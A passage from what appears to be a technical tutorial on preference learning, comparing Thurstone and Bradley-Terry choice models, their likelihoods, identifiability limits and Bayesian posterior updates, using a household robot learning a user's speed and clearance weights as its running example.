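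Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices leave a more serious ambiguity. When three or more options have unknown average rewards and freely correlated Gaussian noise, infinitely many combinations of rewards and correlations give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair, even after conventions remove the harmless ambiguity. Collecting more pairwise choices therefore can't determine which combination is right.

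If all the options have the same average reward, for example, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. Suppose the robot has a straight path and two nearly identical long ones, all equally good on average and equally noisy. If their noise is independent, a user offered all three picks the straight path a third of the time. If the noise on the two long paths has a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 45%, even though the pairwise choice probabilities are the same.

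Counting unknowns suggests why the problem is general. Three options give three pairwise probabilities, but the model has two reward differences and three noise variances, which leaves four unknowns after fixing the arbitrary scale. Thurstone noticed in 1927 that a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than equations, so he assumed the same correlation for all pairs.

Rankings of three options contain the missing information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the probabilities of all these rankings determine both the rewards and the correlations, apart from what is set by convention. A researcher can also calculate these probabilities by asking people for the best of three options and the better of two, because the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three.

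The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and no method can do much better. But the guarantee is too loose for planning an experiment because it includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every ranking of three options. There are six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸.

In practice, the method worked with far less data. In simulations, the researchers predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When all options had equal average rewards and correlated noise, a logistic model and a Gaussian model trained on pairs both had a median accuracy of about 50%. A Gaussian model trained on three-way choices reached 67% or 79%, depending on the pattern of correlations. The gains on real data were small. On sushi rankings where everyone had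 ranked every item, the three-way model scored 68%, compared with 66% for the logistic model and 65% for the pairwise Gaussian model. On film ratings, the three-way model did about as well as the logistic model.

In these datasets, the "noise" is mostly lasting differences between people. Viewers who like *Spider-Man* tend to like *Spider-Man 2*, so knowing one opinion helps predict the other. A household robot has only one user, and in Thurstone's model that user's noise is new at every query, so the robot can't use one answer to predict the noise in the next.

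The theorem also allows the noise to vary freely between options, and a robot that assumes a particular pattern can sometimes test it with pairwise choices. If shifting priorities were the only noise, halving every feature difference between two paths would leave the choice probability unchanged, whereas in Case V it would move the probability closer to one half. A robot that can ask only a few questions will probably have to assume Case V or something equally simple.

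### Adding noise to an ideal chooser

Case V also entered Bayesian machine learning through *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. In that paper, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) wanted to learn an unknown function f that gives each item a value, using only pairwise preferences. They started with an error-free likelihood, which assumes that the chooser always picks the item with the higher value.

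To tolerate mistakes, they added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both values and averaged the ideal chooser's decisions over all possible noise:

P(v chosen) = ∫∫ P_ideal(v chosen | f(v) + δ_v, f(u) + δ_u) · N(δ_v; 0, σ²) · N(δ_u; 0, σ²) dδ_v dδ_u = Φ((f(v) − f(u))/(√2·σ))

Here N(δ; 0, σ²) is the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance σ². The ideal chooser's probability is always 0 or 1, so the integral is the total probability of the noise values for which the ideal chooser picks v. Thurstone derived the same probability. The formula is his Case V with σ in place of s, although Chu and Ghahramani presented the likelihood as new.

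But Thurstone used it to explain why people are inconsistent, while Chu and Ghahramani used it to allow for errors in the data. They note that the noise could in principle have any distribution. A Gaussian is convenient in their method because the prior over f, a Gaussian process, is also Gaussian.

Researchers still choose the probit likelihood for this reason. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a system for matching users with language models, uses this likelihood because it follows from Gaussian noise and works well with Gaussian process priors. The paper also argues that Bradley-Terry models mainly produce single best estimates and offer limited support for measuring uncertainty. People often use them that way, but Bayes' rule works with the logistic likelihood too.

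### Learning a policy from short runs

Wilson and colleagues applied Chu and Ghahramani's probit likelihood to an expert's choices between short runs. The unknown parameters θ describe a target policy (a rule for how to act in each state), whereas w in the coffee example describes a reward. In state s, the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(φ(s)·θ_a), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and θ_a contains the parameters for that action.

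Because there is no reward function, the model needs another way to say which run is better. It assumes that the expert prefers the run that looks more like what the target policy would have done. At each time step, the model measures how far apart two runs are in state and in action, and it adds these distances over the whole run. It then averages over the runs that the target policy might produce from the same starting state. The result, d(ξ, θ), is the expected distance between a run ξ and the target behaviour. The probability that the expert prefers run i to run j is

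P(i chosen) = Φ((d(ξ_j, θ) − d(ξ_i, θ))/σ_r)

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the expert's noise. There is no √2 because the model adds noise once, to the comparison as a whole, so σ_r corresponds to √2·s. If run i is at distance 3 from the target behaviour, run j is at distance 1 and σ_r is 1, the expert picks i with probability Φ(−2), or about 2%.

In effect, the negative of the distance replaces the reward, so a run that achieves the goal better than the target policy does is still rated worse for being different. Rescaling a state variable, such as from metres to centimetres, changes which differences matter. A policy also specifies what to do but not why. A robot that has learned how much its user values clearance can plan a new path when the laptop moves, while a learned policy will adapt only as far as its features and parameters allow.

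The researchers tested the method on four standard simulated tasks.

- The acrobot is a two-link robot that hangs from a bar and has to swing itself up into a balanced handstand. Its policy has 12 parameters.
- The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a steep hill and has to rock back and forth to build up energy. Its policy has 16 parameters.
- The cart-pole is a cart that has to keep a pole upright without moving far from the centre. Its policy has 12 parameters.
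- The bicycle has to stay upright for 30,000 steps while the rider turns the handlebars or shifts their weight. Its policy has 100 parameters.

For the acrobot and the mountain car, each run in a query lasted 10 steps. Bicycle runs lasted 300 steps, only a few seconds of riding. A program replaced the human expert. It used a near-optimal, hand-designed policy, and its answers had the same kind of noise as in the model. The learner started from a Gaussian prior over θ and had no access to the task's reward, which the researchers used only to score the policies it learned.

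They compared three ways of choosing queries. Random selection showed runs from two policies drawn from the prior. "Query by disagreement" drew two policies from the posterior and searched for starting states where they behaved differently. "Expected belief change" generated candidate queries and picked the one whose answer would change the posterior most on average.

The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries. How much the choice of query mattered depended on the task. For the mountain car, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match its performance with 50 queries chosen by expected belief change. Careful selection also helped a lot with the cart-pole. In both tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so with random queries the expert often had to compare two runs that were hard to tell apart.

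Selecting queries carefully made little difference in the other two tasks. For the acrobot, 25 random queries were enough to identify the target. Random queries also worked well for the bicycle, because the runs started close to balance, where good policies are not rare and are easy to distinguish from bad ones. Expected belief change was slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

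These results show that a program can recover a policy with up to 100 parameters from noisy comparisons of short runs, provided the likelihood is correct. Because the simulated expert was designed to follow a Gaussian curve, the experiments can't test how well that curve describes people's choices.

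## How far the two likelihoods disagree

Once the logistic and Gaussian curves share a scale, their choice probabilities never differ by as much as one percentage point, so the simulated expert of Wilson and colleagues would have given nearly the same answers if it had followed a logistic curve instead of a Gaussian one. But in the tails, where one option is far better than the other, the two models give very different odds that the expert picks the worse option, so a robot would react differently to such a mistake depending on which model it used.

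### Putting the curves on one scale

The Bradley-Terry model expresses reliability as β and Thurstone's Case V expresses it as s, so comparing their curves requires a conversion. Let z = Δ/(√2·s), the reward difference in standard deviations of the noise difference. The Thurstonian choice probability is then Φ(z), and the closest logistic curve is logistic(1.702z). The factor 1.702 minimizes the largest gap between the curves, which is about 0.95 percentage points.

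| z | Thurstone, Φ(z) | Bradley-Terry, logistic(1.702z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.40% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.89% |

The curves cross at z = 0 and again near z = 1.2, where both give about an 89% chance of choosing the better option. The Bradley-Terry chooser is slightly more reliable between these points and slightly less reliable beyond z = 1.2. The gap stays small in percentage points, but the ratio between the chances of a mistake keeps growing. Mistakes are more than four times as likely under Bradley-Terry at z = 3 and 35 times as likely at z = 4.

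In the original parameters, the match is β = 1.702/(√2·s), or about 1.2/s. For the user with w = (1, 2) and s = 0.5, this gives β = 2.4. That user mistakenly picks the straight path past the laptop 12.9% of the time under Thurstone and 12.7% of the time under Bradley-Terry.

Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, use a different conversion factor, π/√3 or about 1.81, which gives the two noise differences the same variance. The largest gap then rises to 2.3 percentage points, because the logistic curve is steeper in the middle and has fatter tails than a Gaussian curve with the same variance. Tsukida and Gupta point out that Bradley-Terry then gives slightly smaller reward differences when people are nearly evenly split and slightly larger ones when they almost agree. If people choose A 60% of the time, the estimated difference is 0.22 standard deviations under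 Bradley-Terry and 0.25 under Thurstone. At 99%, the estimates are 2.53 and 2.33. The factor matters only for comparing the models on paper, since a robot that fits β or s to a person's answers finds the right scale in the process.

### Predictions along a chain

A chain of comparisons shows how the two curves differ without any conversion factor. Choices from a single pair can't distinguish the models, because each can reproduce any choice probability by adjusting Δ. With three options, the first two comparisons determine the distances, which in turn determine the model's prediction for the third. For example, if a person picks A over B and B over C with the same probability, each model spaces the three options equally and uses that spacing to predict how often the person picks A over C.

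| Probability at each step | A over C, Bradley-Terry | A over C, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.990% | 99.9998% |

If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the two models predict different results for A against C. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, which gives 9,801 to 1 in favor of A, so C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons. Thurstone's model adds the z-values. A probability of 99% corresponds to z = 2.326, the two z-values add to 4.653, and the chance that C beats A is 1.6 in a million. The models differ by a factor of about 60 on how often C beats A, although they agree exactly on the other two pairs.

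The step from B to C doubles the distance from A. In the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the distance squares the odds, so a 1-in-100 upset becomes about a 1-in-10,000 upset. In the Thurstonian model, the chance of an upset depends mainly on e^(−z²/2), so doubling z makes the exponent four times as large.

The difference between the two likelihoods is easy to miss in ordinary data. In the Vienna survey that Cattelan analyzed, students preferred London to Paris 65.7% of the time and Paris to Stockholm 71.9% of the time, with each "no preference" counted as half a choice for each school. From these two figures, Bradley-Terry predicts a preference for London over Stockholm 83.1% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 83.8%. The actual figure was 85.6%. With 303 students, its standard error is about two percentage points, roughly three times the gap between the predictions.

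With steps of 75%, even an experimenter who knew both step probabilities exactly would need about 5,300 direct comparisons of A and C to have an 80% chance of telling the models apart with a standard 5% test. With steps of 90%, the experimenter would need roughly 1,500.

### How strongly a surprising choice counts

Suppose the user picks A, and the robot is considering weights under which A is much worse than B, so that Δ is very negative. The log-likelihood of the choice shows how strongly it counts against those weights. Under Bradley-Terry,

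ln P(A chosen) = −ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)) ≈ βΔ

because e^(−βΔ) is so large that adding 1 hardly changes it. The log-likelihood therefore falls along a straight line, losing β for every further unit of reward by which A is worse.

Φ has no such simple formula, but its tail has a simple bound. Write φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) for the standard normal density. For negative z, Φ(z) is the area under φ to the left of z, and every point t in that region has t/z ≥ 1. So

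Φ(z) = ∫ φ(t) dt ≤ ∫ (t/z)·φ(t) dt = φ(z)/|z|

where both integrals run from −∞ to z. The bound becomes more accurate further out, and at z = −4 it is only 6% too high. Taking logarithms gives

ln P(A chosen) ≈ −z²/2 − ln(|z|·√(2π)), with z²/2 = Δ²/(4s²)

The Thurstonian log-likelihood falls quadratically as z becomes more negative, so its penalty eventually far exceeds the Bradley-Terry one. At z = −5, the log-likelihood is about −15 under Thurstone and −8.5 under Bradley-Terry on the matched scale, which makes the choice about 700 times less likely under Thurstone.

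The slope of the log-likelihood measures how hard the answer pushes the estimate of Δ upwards. The slopes are

- β·P(B chosen) under Bradley-Terry, which can never exceed β, and
- φ(z)/(Φ(z)·√2·s) under Thurstone, which is close to |Δ|/(2s²) for a very surprising choice and has no upper limit.

On the matched scale, measured per noise unit, the slope at z = −2 is 1.65 under Bradley-Terry and 2.37 under Thurstone. At z = −5, it is almost unchanged under Bradley-Terry, at 1.70, but rises to 5.19 under Thurstone.

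With a linear reward, the push on the weights is this slope times the difference between the two feature vectors, ψ_A − ψ_B. In the coffee example the features range from 0 to 1, so under Bradley-Terry there is a limit to how hard one answer can push each weight. But if a feature can take extreme values, a single answer can still have a very large effect.

A Thurstonian robot makes a larger correction after a very surprising answer than after a mildly surprising one, while a Bradley-Terry robot makes almost the same correction after both. If the user answered deliberately and the robot had misjudged them, the larger correction moves the estimate faster in the right direction, but if the answer was an accidental tap, it distorts the posterior more. The robot can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

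### What one comparison can teach

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer is expected to pin down the reward difference. For a link function F, whose slope is F′, it is

I(z) = F′(z)²/(F(z)·(1 − F(z)))

After n independent answers to the same query, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n·I). The table shows the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1 noise units, with both models on the matched scale.

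| True difference z | Answers needed, Bradley-Terry | Answers needed, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 157 |
| 1 | 265 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,110 | 760 |
| 3 | 5,800 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 31,000 | 177,000 |

Under both models, a comparison is most informative about the size of the difference when the options are equally good, and nearly useless when one is far better. Asking a thousand people whether they prefer coffee to sand would show that coffee is better, but not by how much. Comparisons are slightly more informative under Bradley-Terry when the difference is near zero, and more informative under Thurstone when it is moderate. Beyond about z = 2.8, they are again more informative under Bradley-Terry, because the worse option is still chosen often enough to help estimate the difference.

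The models also differ in how much each answer narrows the estimate. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-likelihood has the same curvature at a given Δ whichever option the person picks, so both answers narrow the estimate equally and only push it in different directions. Under Thurstone, a surprising answer narrows it more than an expected one, and at z = 3 the curvature after the surprising answer is about 70 times as large. A Thurstonian robot therefore usually learns almost nothing from a lopsided question, but very occasionally learns a lot.

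In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derived a bound on the error in a neural network's estimate of a reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a choice probability, so it grows without limit as one response becomes certain to win. They conclude that the responses being compared should be fairly close in reward.

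Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, studied tournaments in which results follow the Bradley-Terry model. As the teams' strengths grew more unequal, round-robin tournaments, in which every team plays every other, became less efficient compared with the best possible schedule of the same size. Swiss tournaments, which use earlier results to choose each round's pairings, lost efficiency more slowly. This makes sense because a round robin between very unequal teams includes many games whose results are almost certain in advance.

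### A family that contains both

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) derives a family of models from a competition for points, with Bradley-Terry at one end and Thurstone at the other. Players A and B score points at random moments, each at a constant average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time each player needs follows a gamma distribution with shape r, so the probability that A wins is the probability that A's gamma variable is smaller than B's.

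If r = 1, the first point decides the game. A wins with probability equal to A's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with rates as strengths. As r grows, the result depends on more small random events, whose sum is approximately Gaussian, and in the limit the model becomes Thurstone's Case V. When r is a whole number, the first player to reach r points also wins a best-of-(2r − 1) match, just as the first to win two sets wins a best-of-three tennis match.

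In the chain example, the intermediate model with r = 2 turns two steps of 75% into 90.5% for A over C, almost halfway between the 90.0% of Bradley-Terry and the 91.1% of Thurstone. With steps of 99%, the chance of an upset is about 46 in a million, compared with 102 for Bradley-Terry and 1.6 for Thurstone. If an option's reward is the logarithm of its scoring rate, the log-likelihood of a surprising choice eventually becomes linear in the reward gap for every finite r, because a much weaker option has to win r unlikely points, and the tail is quadratic only in the Thurstone limit.

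The family also reduces the choice between two models to estimating one number, r. Data could in principle determine r, but the curves for different values are so similar that estimating it takes a very large sample.

### How much data it takes to tell them apart

Stern examined this question in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). "Linear" means the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores, as it does in both models. Hamilton and colleagues cite this paper and a 1967 paper by Chambers and Cox for the conclusion that the fitted models are usually very similar.

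Chambers and Cox studied how to choose between logistic and probit curves for yes-or-no outcomes in general. As Giles (2016) describes in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, they looked for the test most likely to reject the logistic curve if the probit curve was correct, and then swapped the roles. In simulations, the tests needed relatively large samples to have much chance of detecting the wrong curve.

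Giles also summarizes a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who tested five measures of fit for picking the right curve. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome was much more common, only Akaike's information criterion and the deviance information criterion were effective, and they needed at least 1,000 observations.

The finding about balance doesn't carry over directly to pairwise choices, because the labels A and B are arbitrary. Swapping them turns a choice of A into a choice of B without changing either likelihood, so any dataset can be made to look balanced or unbalanced. The number of lopsided queries probably matters instead, since the curves differ most in the tails. But these queries also give the least information about the size of a reward difference, so a robot that sticks to informative questions will collect data poorly suited to checking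 its link function.

Sun and colleagues give mathematical convenience and better fit to data as their reasons for preferring the logistic curve, and they cite work on chess ratings. Chess has far more data than a household robot ever will, but those data describe chess players and don't establish which curve describes a person watching a robot arm.

A robot cannot realistically choose between the links from only ten or even a hundred answers, and other parts of the model, such as β, matter more. For the user with w = (1, 2), raising β from 1 to 3 reduces mistakes on the original query from 31% to 8%, whereas switching links on the matched scale changes the mistake rate by less than one percentage point.

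### If only the ranking matters

A program that generates twenty responses and returns the one with the highest score will return the same response if every score is doubled, or changed in any other way that keeps the scores in order. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary for training reward models. A learned reward only has to be an increasing function of the true one, so it does not have to give accurate choice probabilities.

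Sun and colleagues assume only that people pick the better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference in reward is larger. This assumption is weaker than those of Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, which both satisfy it. They then prove that a model which agrees closely enough with people's recorded choices also puts most pairs in the right order.

As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, one study trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The study compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six base language models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifier is workable and more flexible.

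The guarantee applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the recorded choices. When many comparisons are close, people's choices are too noisy for any model to reach that level, even one that uses the true reward.

If the robot's reward is linear, any error from a wrong link has to go into the weights, which determine the ranking. An increasing function can rescale rewards unevenly, for example by stretching large differences more than small ones, but w·ψ can't be rescaled this way and remain a weighted sum of the same features.

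Suppose the robot has asked two questions so many times that it knows the choice probabilities exactly. When two paths differ only in speed, by 1, the user picks the faster one 99% of the time. When they differ only in clearance, by 0.5, the user picks the one with more clearance 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the weight on speed is ln(99)/(2·ln(3)), or 2.09, times the weight on clearance. Under Thurstone, it is 2.326/(2·0.674), or 1.72, times the weight on clearance.

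Now the robot must choose between two new paths, one of which is faster by 0.4 but has 0.75 less clearance. The faster path is better if speed matters more than 0.75/0.4 = 1.875 times as much as clearance. So a Bradley-Terry robot takes the faster path and a Thurstonian robot takes the other, even though both learned from the same answers.

In this example, the Bradley-Terry robot predicts that the user will pick the faster path 55% of the time, and the Thurstonian robot predicts 47%. Both models put the paths close to even, so whichever model is right, the user loses little by getting the other robot's choice. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that the link can change the ranking but tends to do so among options that are almost equally good.

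The sizes of the reward differences matter more directly when the robot can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Suppose a user prefers fast coffee to slow coffee 99% of the time, and slow coffee to no coffee 75% of the time. A shortcut would make the delivery fast, but if it is blocked, no coffee arrives. A robot that maximizes average reward should take the shortcut if the chance that it is open exceeds 19% under Bradley-Terry, or 22% under Thurstone. Both models rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the thresholds differ because the models infer different relative sizes for the gaps between them.

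The reward scale also matters when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning and penalize it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training weighs the reward against the penalty, so a nonlinear change to the reward scale changes the result even if the ranking of responses stays the same. Sun and colleagues make their claim for settings without this trade-off, such as sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

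A ranking also can't show whether the best available option is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models because their scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. It adds labels that rate responses as good, normal or bad. Switching to the Thurstonian likelihood would not solve the problem, since it also depends only on differences in reward.

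## Updating the posterior after a choice

With only a few candidate weight vectors, we can compute the update after an answer by hand. Suppose the robot considers three possibilities: the user cares only about speed, w = (1, 0), only about clearance, w = (0, 1), or about both equally, w = (0.7, 0.7). Each has a prior probability of 1/3. The robot measures speed in tenths of a metre per second and clearance in tens of centimetres, so feature differences can be larger than 1.

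The robot offers the user two paths, A and B. A is 0.2 metres per second faster but passes 10 centimetres closer to the laptop. A's features exceed B's by (2, −1), so Δ = 2w₁ − w₂. The user picks B. The table shows the result for the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and for the Thurstonian model on the matched scale, where √2·s = 1.702.

| Weights | Δ | P(B chosen), Bradley-Terry | Posterior | P(B chosen), Thurstone | Posterior |
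|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.119 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.10 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.332 | 0.28 | 0.340 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.731 | 0.62 | 0.722 | 0.61 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior probability is that row's likelihood divided by its column total. For (1, 0) under Bradley-Terry, that is 0.119/(0.119 + 0.332 + 0.731), or 0.10. The two models' posteriors differ by no more than about one percentage point.

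Odds are often easier to work with. The posterior odds between two settings of the weights are their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. Here (0, 1) and (1, 0) had equal prior probability, so after the answer, (0, 1) is about six times as probable as (1, 0), because 0.731/0.119 is about 6.1.

### Recovering from a slip

Suppose the robot starts again from the same prior with a more lopsided query. Path A is 0.8 metres per second faster and 40 centimetres closer than path B, a difference of (8, −4), and the user again picks B.

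| Weights | Δ | P(B chosen), Bradley-Terry | Posterior | P(B chosen), Thurstone | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 0.00034 | 0.0003 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000012 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2.8 | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | 0.982 | 0.945 | 0.991 | 0.952 |

Both posteriors now strongly favour (0, 1) and would look the same on a chart, but the Thurstone posterior gives (1, 0) much less probability. The likelihood of (1, 0) is about 3 in 10,000 under Bradley-Terry and 1 in a million under Thurstone, because the Gaussian tail falls much faster than the logistic tail.

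This matters if the user does care only about speed and tapped B by accident. Suppose the robot repeats the (2, −1) query and the user picks A every time. The setting (0, 1) falls behind (1, 0) after 7 answers under Bradley-Terry and 12 under Thurstone. The setting (0.7, 0.7) is harder to rule out because a user with those weights would usually pick A too, so each A multiplies the odds of (1, 0) against it by only about 1.3.

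| | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of (0.7, 0.7) against (1, 0) after the slip | 171 to 1 | 38,000 to 1 |
| Answers until (1, 0) leads, if the user always picks A | 19 | 37 |
| Typical number, if the user picks B 12% of the time | 42 | 82 |
| Typical number with a (1, −2) query instead | 15 | 35 |

The third row is more realistic, since both models give a user with weights (1, 0) about a 12% chance of picking B from the (2, −1) query. The last row uses a better question, with a difference of (1, −2). A user with weights (1, 0) usually picks A and one with weights (0.7, 0.7) usually picks B, so each answer separates them more.

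The slip makes (1, 0) about 260 times less likely under Thurstone than under Bradley-Terry, but the Thurstonian robot needs only about twice as many answers to recover. Each answer multiplies the odds, so the number of answers needed depends on the logarithm of the factor by which the slip lowered the odds.

### A plane through the origin

The update can also be described geometrically. Let d = ψ_A − ψ_B be the feature difference, so that Δ = w·d. The two options are equally good when w·d = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The hyperplane divides the weight space into two half-spaces, one containing the weights that favour A and the other containing those that favour B.

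For the (2, −1) query, the boundary is the line w₂ = 2w₁. A user above this line, who values 10 centimetres of clearance more than 0.2 metres per second of speed, prefers B. If people never made mistakes, a choice of B would eliminate all weights below the line. If the user then picked A from a query with a difference of (4, −1), that choice would eliminate all weights above w₂ = 4w₁. In the remaining wedge, a unit of clearance is worth between two and four units of speed. With more features, the weights that agree with every answer form a cone with its tip at the origin.

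A noisy likelihood shifts belief towards one side of the boundary without ruling out the other. The likelihood changes more sharply around the boundary when d is longer. The (2, −1) and (8, −4) queries share the same boundary, so an error-free model would treat the two answers as identical. Under Bradley-Terry, the likelihood rises from 12% to 88% within 0.9 of the boundary on either side for the (2, −1) query, and within 0.22 for the (8, −4) query.

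Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this geometry to fit weights without any probabilities. Their method keeps the cone of weights consistent with every answer so far, and constructs each new pair of paths so that its plane passes through a central point of that cone. Some weights remain whichever path the person picks, so the answers never contradict each other. But after one mistaken answer, the true weights lie outside the cone, and later questions cannot reveal the mistake because they only divide the weights that are left.

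Since only directions matter in this picture, researchers often score a robot by the angle between its estimate and the true weights. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the posterior mean, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the mean can score 1 while the robot is still very uncertain. One error-free answer can leave the half of all directions centred on the true one, and the mean of that half points in the true direction. The paper therefore averages the cosine over the whole posterior, which in this case gives 0.64 with two features.

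### A sequence of answers

In symbols, the rule for updating on n answers q₁ to qₙ is

p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) · P(q₁ | w) · P(q₂ | w) · … · P(qₙ | w)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each answer adds its own log-likelihood to the log-prior.

This rule assumes that the answers are independent given w. The robot doesn't know w, so from its point of view the answers are dependent, which is why it can learn from them. Before the first answer to the (2, −1) query, the Bradley-Terry robot assigns a 39% chance that the user will pick B. After the user picks B once, it assigns a 56% chance that the user will pick B if the query is repeated.

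This rule still applies when a robot chooses each question based on earlier answers. The choice depends on w only through what the robot has already seen, so given that data, the probability of asking the question is the same for every w and cancels out of Bayes' rule.

A user who remembers earlier answers violates the product rule's assumption that answers are independent given the reward. Suppose the robot asks the (2, −1) query ten times, and the user thinks about it only the first time, picks B, and then repeats B out of habit. Counting only the first answer gives (0, 1) a posterior probability of 62%, while multiplying in all ten answers raises it to 99.96%.

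Repeating a query also limits what the robot can learn from honest answers. The answer to any query whose difference is a multiple of (2, −1) depends on w only through 2w₁ − w₂. The weights (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4) all make this equal to 2, so they can't be distinguished by such queries. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a system that adapts a language model to a user. The system blends specialist models, each trained on a different reward, and infers the blend from the user's choices between outputs. For summarizing radiology reports, it has 29 rewards whose weights add up to 1, so the weights can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten comparisons can directly inform at most ten of these, and belief about the others can change only where the prior links them to the informed directions.

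### What no number of choices can settle

Suppose the robot could ask every possible query as often as it liked. Two things would remain undetermined.

One thing the choices cannot reveal is the absolute level of reward, because it cancels out of Δ. In a linear model, this problem appears only if some feature has the same value for every path. For example, if the robot carries exactly one cup on every path, a feature that counts cups never contributes to Δ, so the robot never learns that feature's weight.

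The other is the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number changes no choice probability. The size of a person's rewards and the reliability of their choices are therefore confounded. One user might care a little about the laptop and study both paths closely, while another cares a great deal but barely looks at the screen. If both pick the long way round 88% of the time, βΔ is −2 for both, and the robot can't tell them apart from their answers. A robot that serves both users can't tell from their choices alone whose preference is stronger and should take priority when they disagree.

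*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem when inferring players' rewards in a competitive game. If researchers assume the wrong level of randomness, the recovered rewards have the wrong scale. When w is unrestricted, assuming half the true β doubles every estimated weight but leaves their ratios unchanged.

The robot can learn the product βw from choices, but how it divides that product between reward and reliability depends entirely on the prior, so adding a prior does not resolve the ambiguity.

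### Learning size from mistakes

β cancels in the ratio of two reward differences for the same user, so the ratio can be estimated from how often the user makes mistakes on each pair. If the user picks the better option 73% of the time in one pair and 88% in another, the log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second reward difference is about twice the first.

If the user made no mistakes, that evidence would disappear, and the answers would give only the order of the rewards. As *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) notes, when β goes to infinity, a choice becomes the constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of the alternatives. Suppose a user always picks fast coffee over slow coffee and slow coffee over no coffee. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these answers perfectly, but so do 100, 1 and 0.

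The same problem affects maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the scores that fit the data best. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, restate a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for a model with a separate score for every option. A unique finite best fit exists only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A perfectly consistent user's choices never satisfy this condition because the favourite option never loses, so the fit keeps improving as the favourite's score grows. In a Bayesian model, the prior keeps the estimate finite, so it also affects how large the estimated gap is.

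For a linear reward, though, the order of a user's preferences can also reveal the ratios between the weights. Suppose an error-free user keeps choosing between a faster path and one with 10 centimetres more clearance, while the robot gradually increases the speed advantage. If the user switches to the faster path when the advantage reaches 0.2 metres per second, a metre of clearance is worth 2 metres per second of speed. With enough varied queries, the cone of possible weights shrinks to a single direction. That direction gives every ratio between the weights, which is all the robot needs to rank paths, even though the answers contain no information about the length of w.

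People can also report how much better one path is than another, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). Without noise, an answer partway along the scale restricts the weights to a particular plane, whereas an ordinary choice only restricts them to one side of a plane.

Inferring the sizes of reward differences from mistakes also requires β to be the same for every query. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each pair its own attention level, which plays the role of β, and its own default, a tendency to pick one option regardless of reward. Any rewards can then fit the data. For example, if a user picks A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. With attention 1, a reward difference of −5 and a default of 6 fit this as well as a difference of 1 and no default. If the defaults are zero but attention can still vary, any rewards that put each pair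 in the right order fit, so even noisy answers reveal only the order.

The paper argues that neither a Bayesian prior nor more data of the same kind can fix this on its own. Something has to restrict how attention and defaults vary, and the standard likelihoods do so by assuming one β and no defaults. That assumption can fail, for example, if users look more carefully when a cup is about to hit the laptop. The robot would then overestimate the reward differences in those queries.

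### Fixing the scale in practice

Since choices can't settle the level or the scale, researchers choose them by convention.

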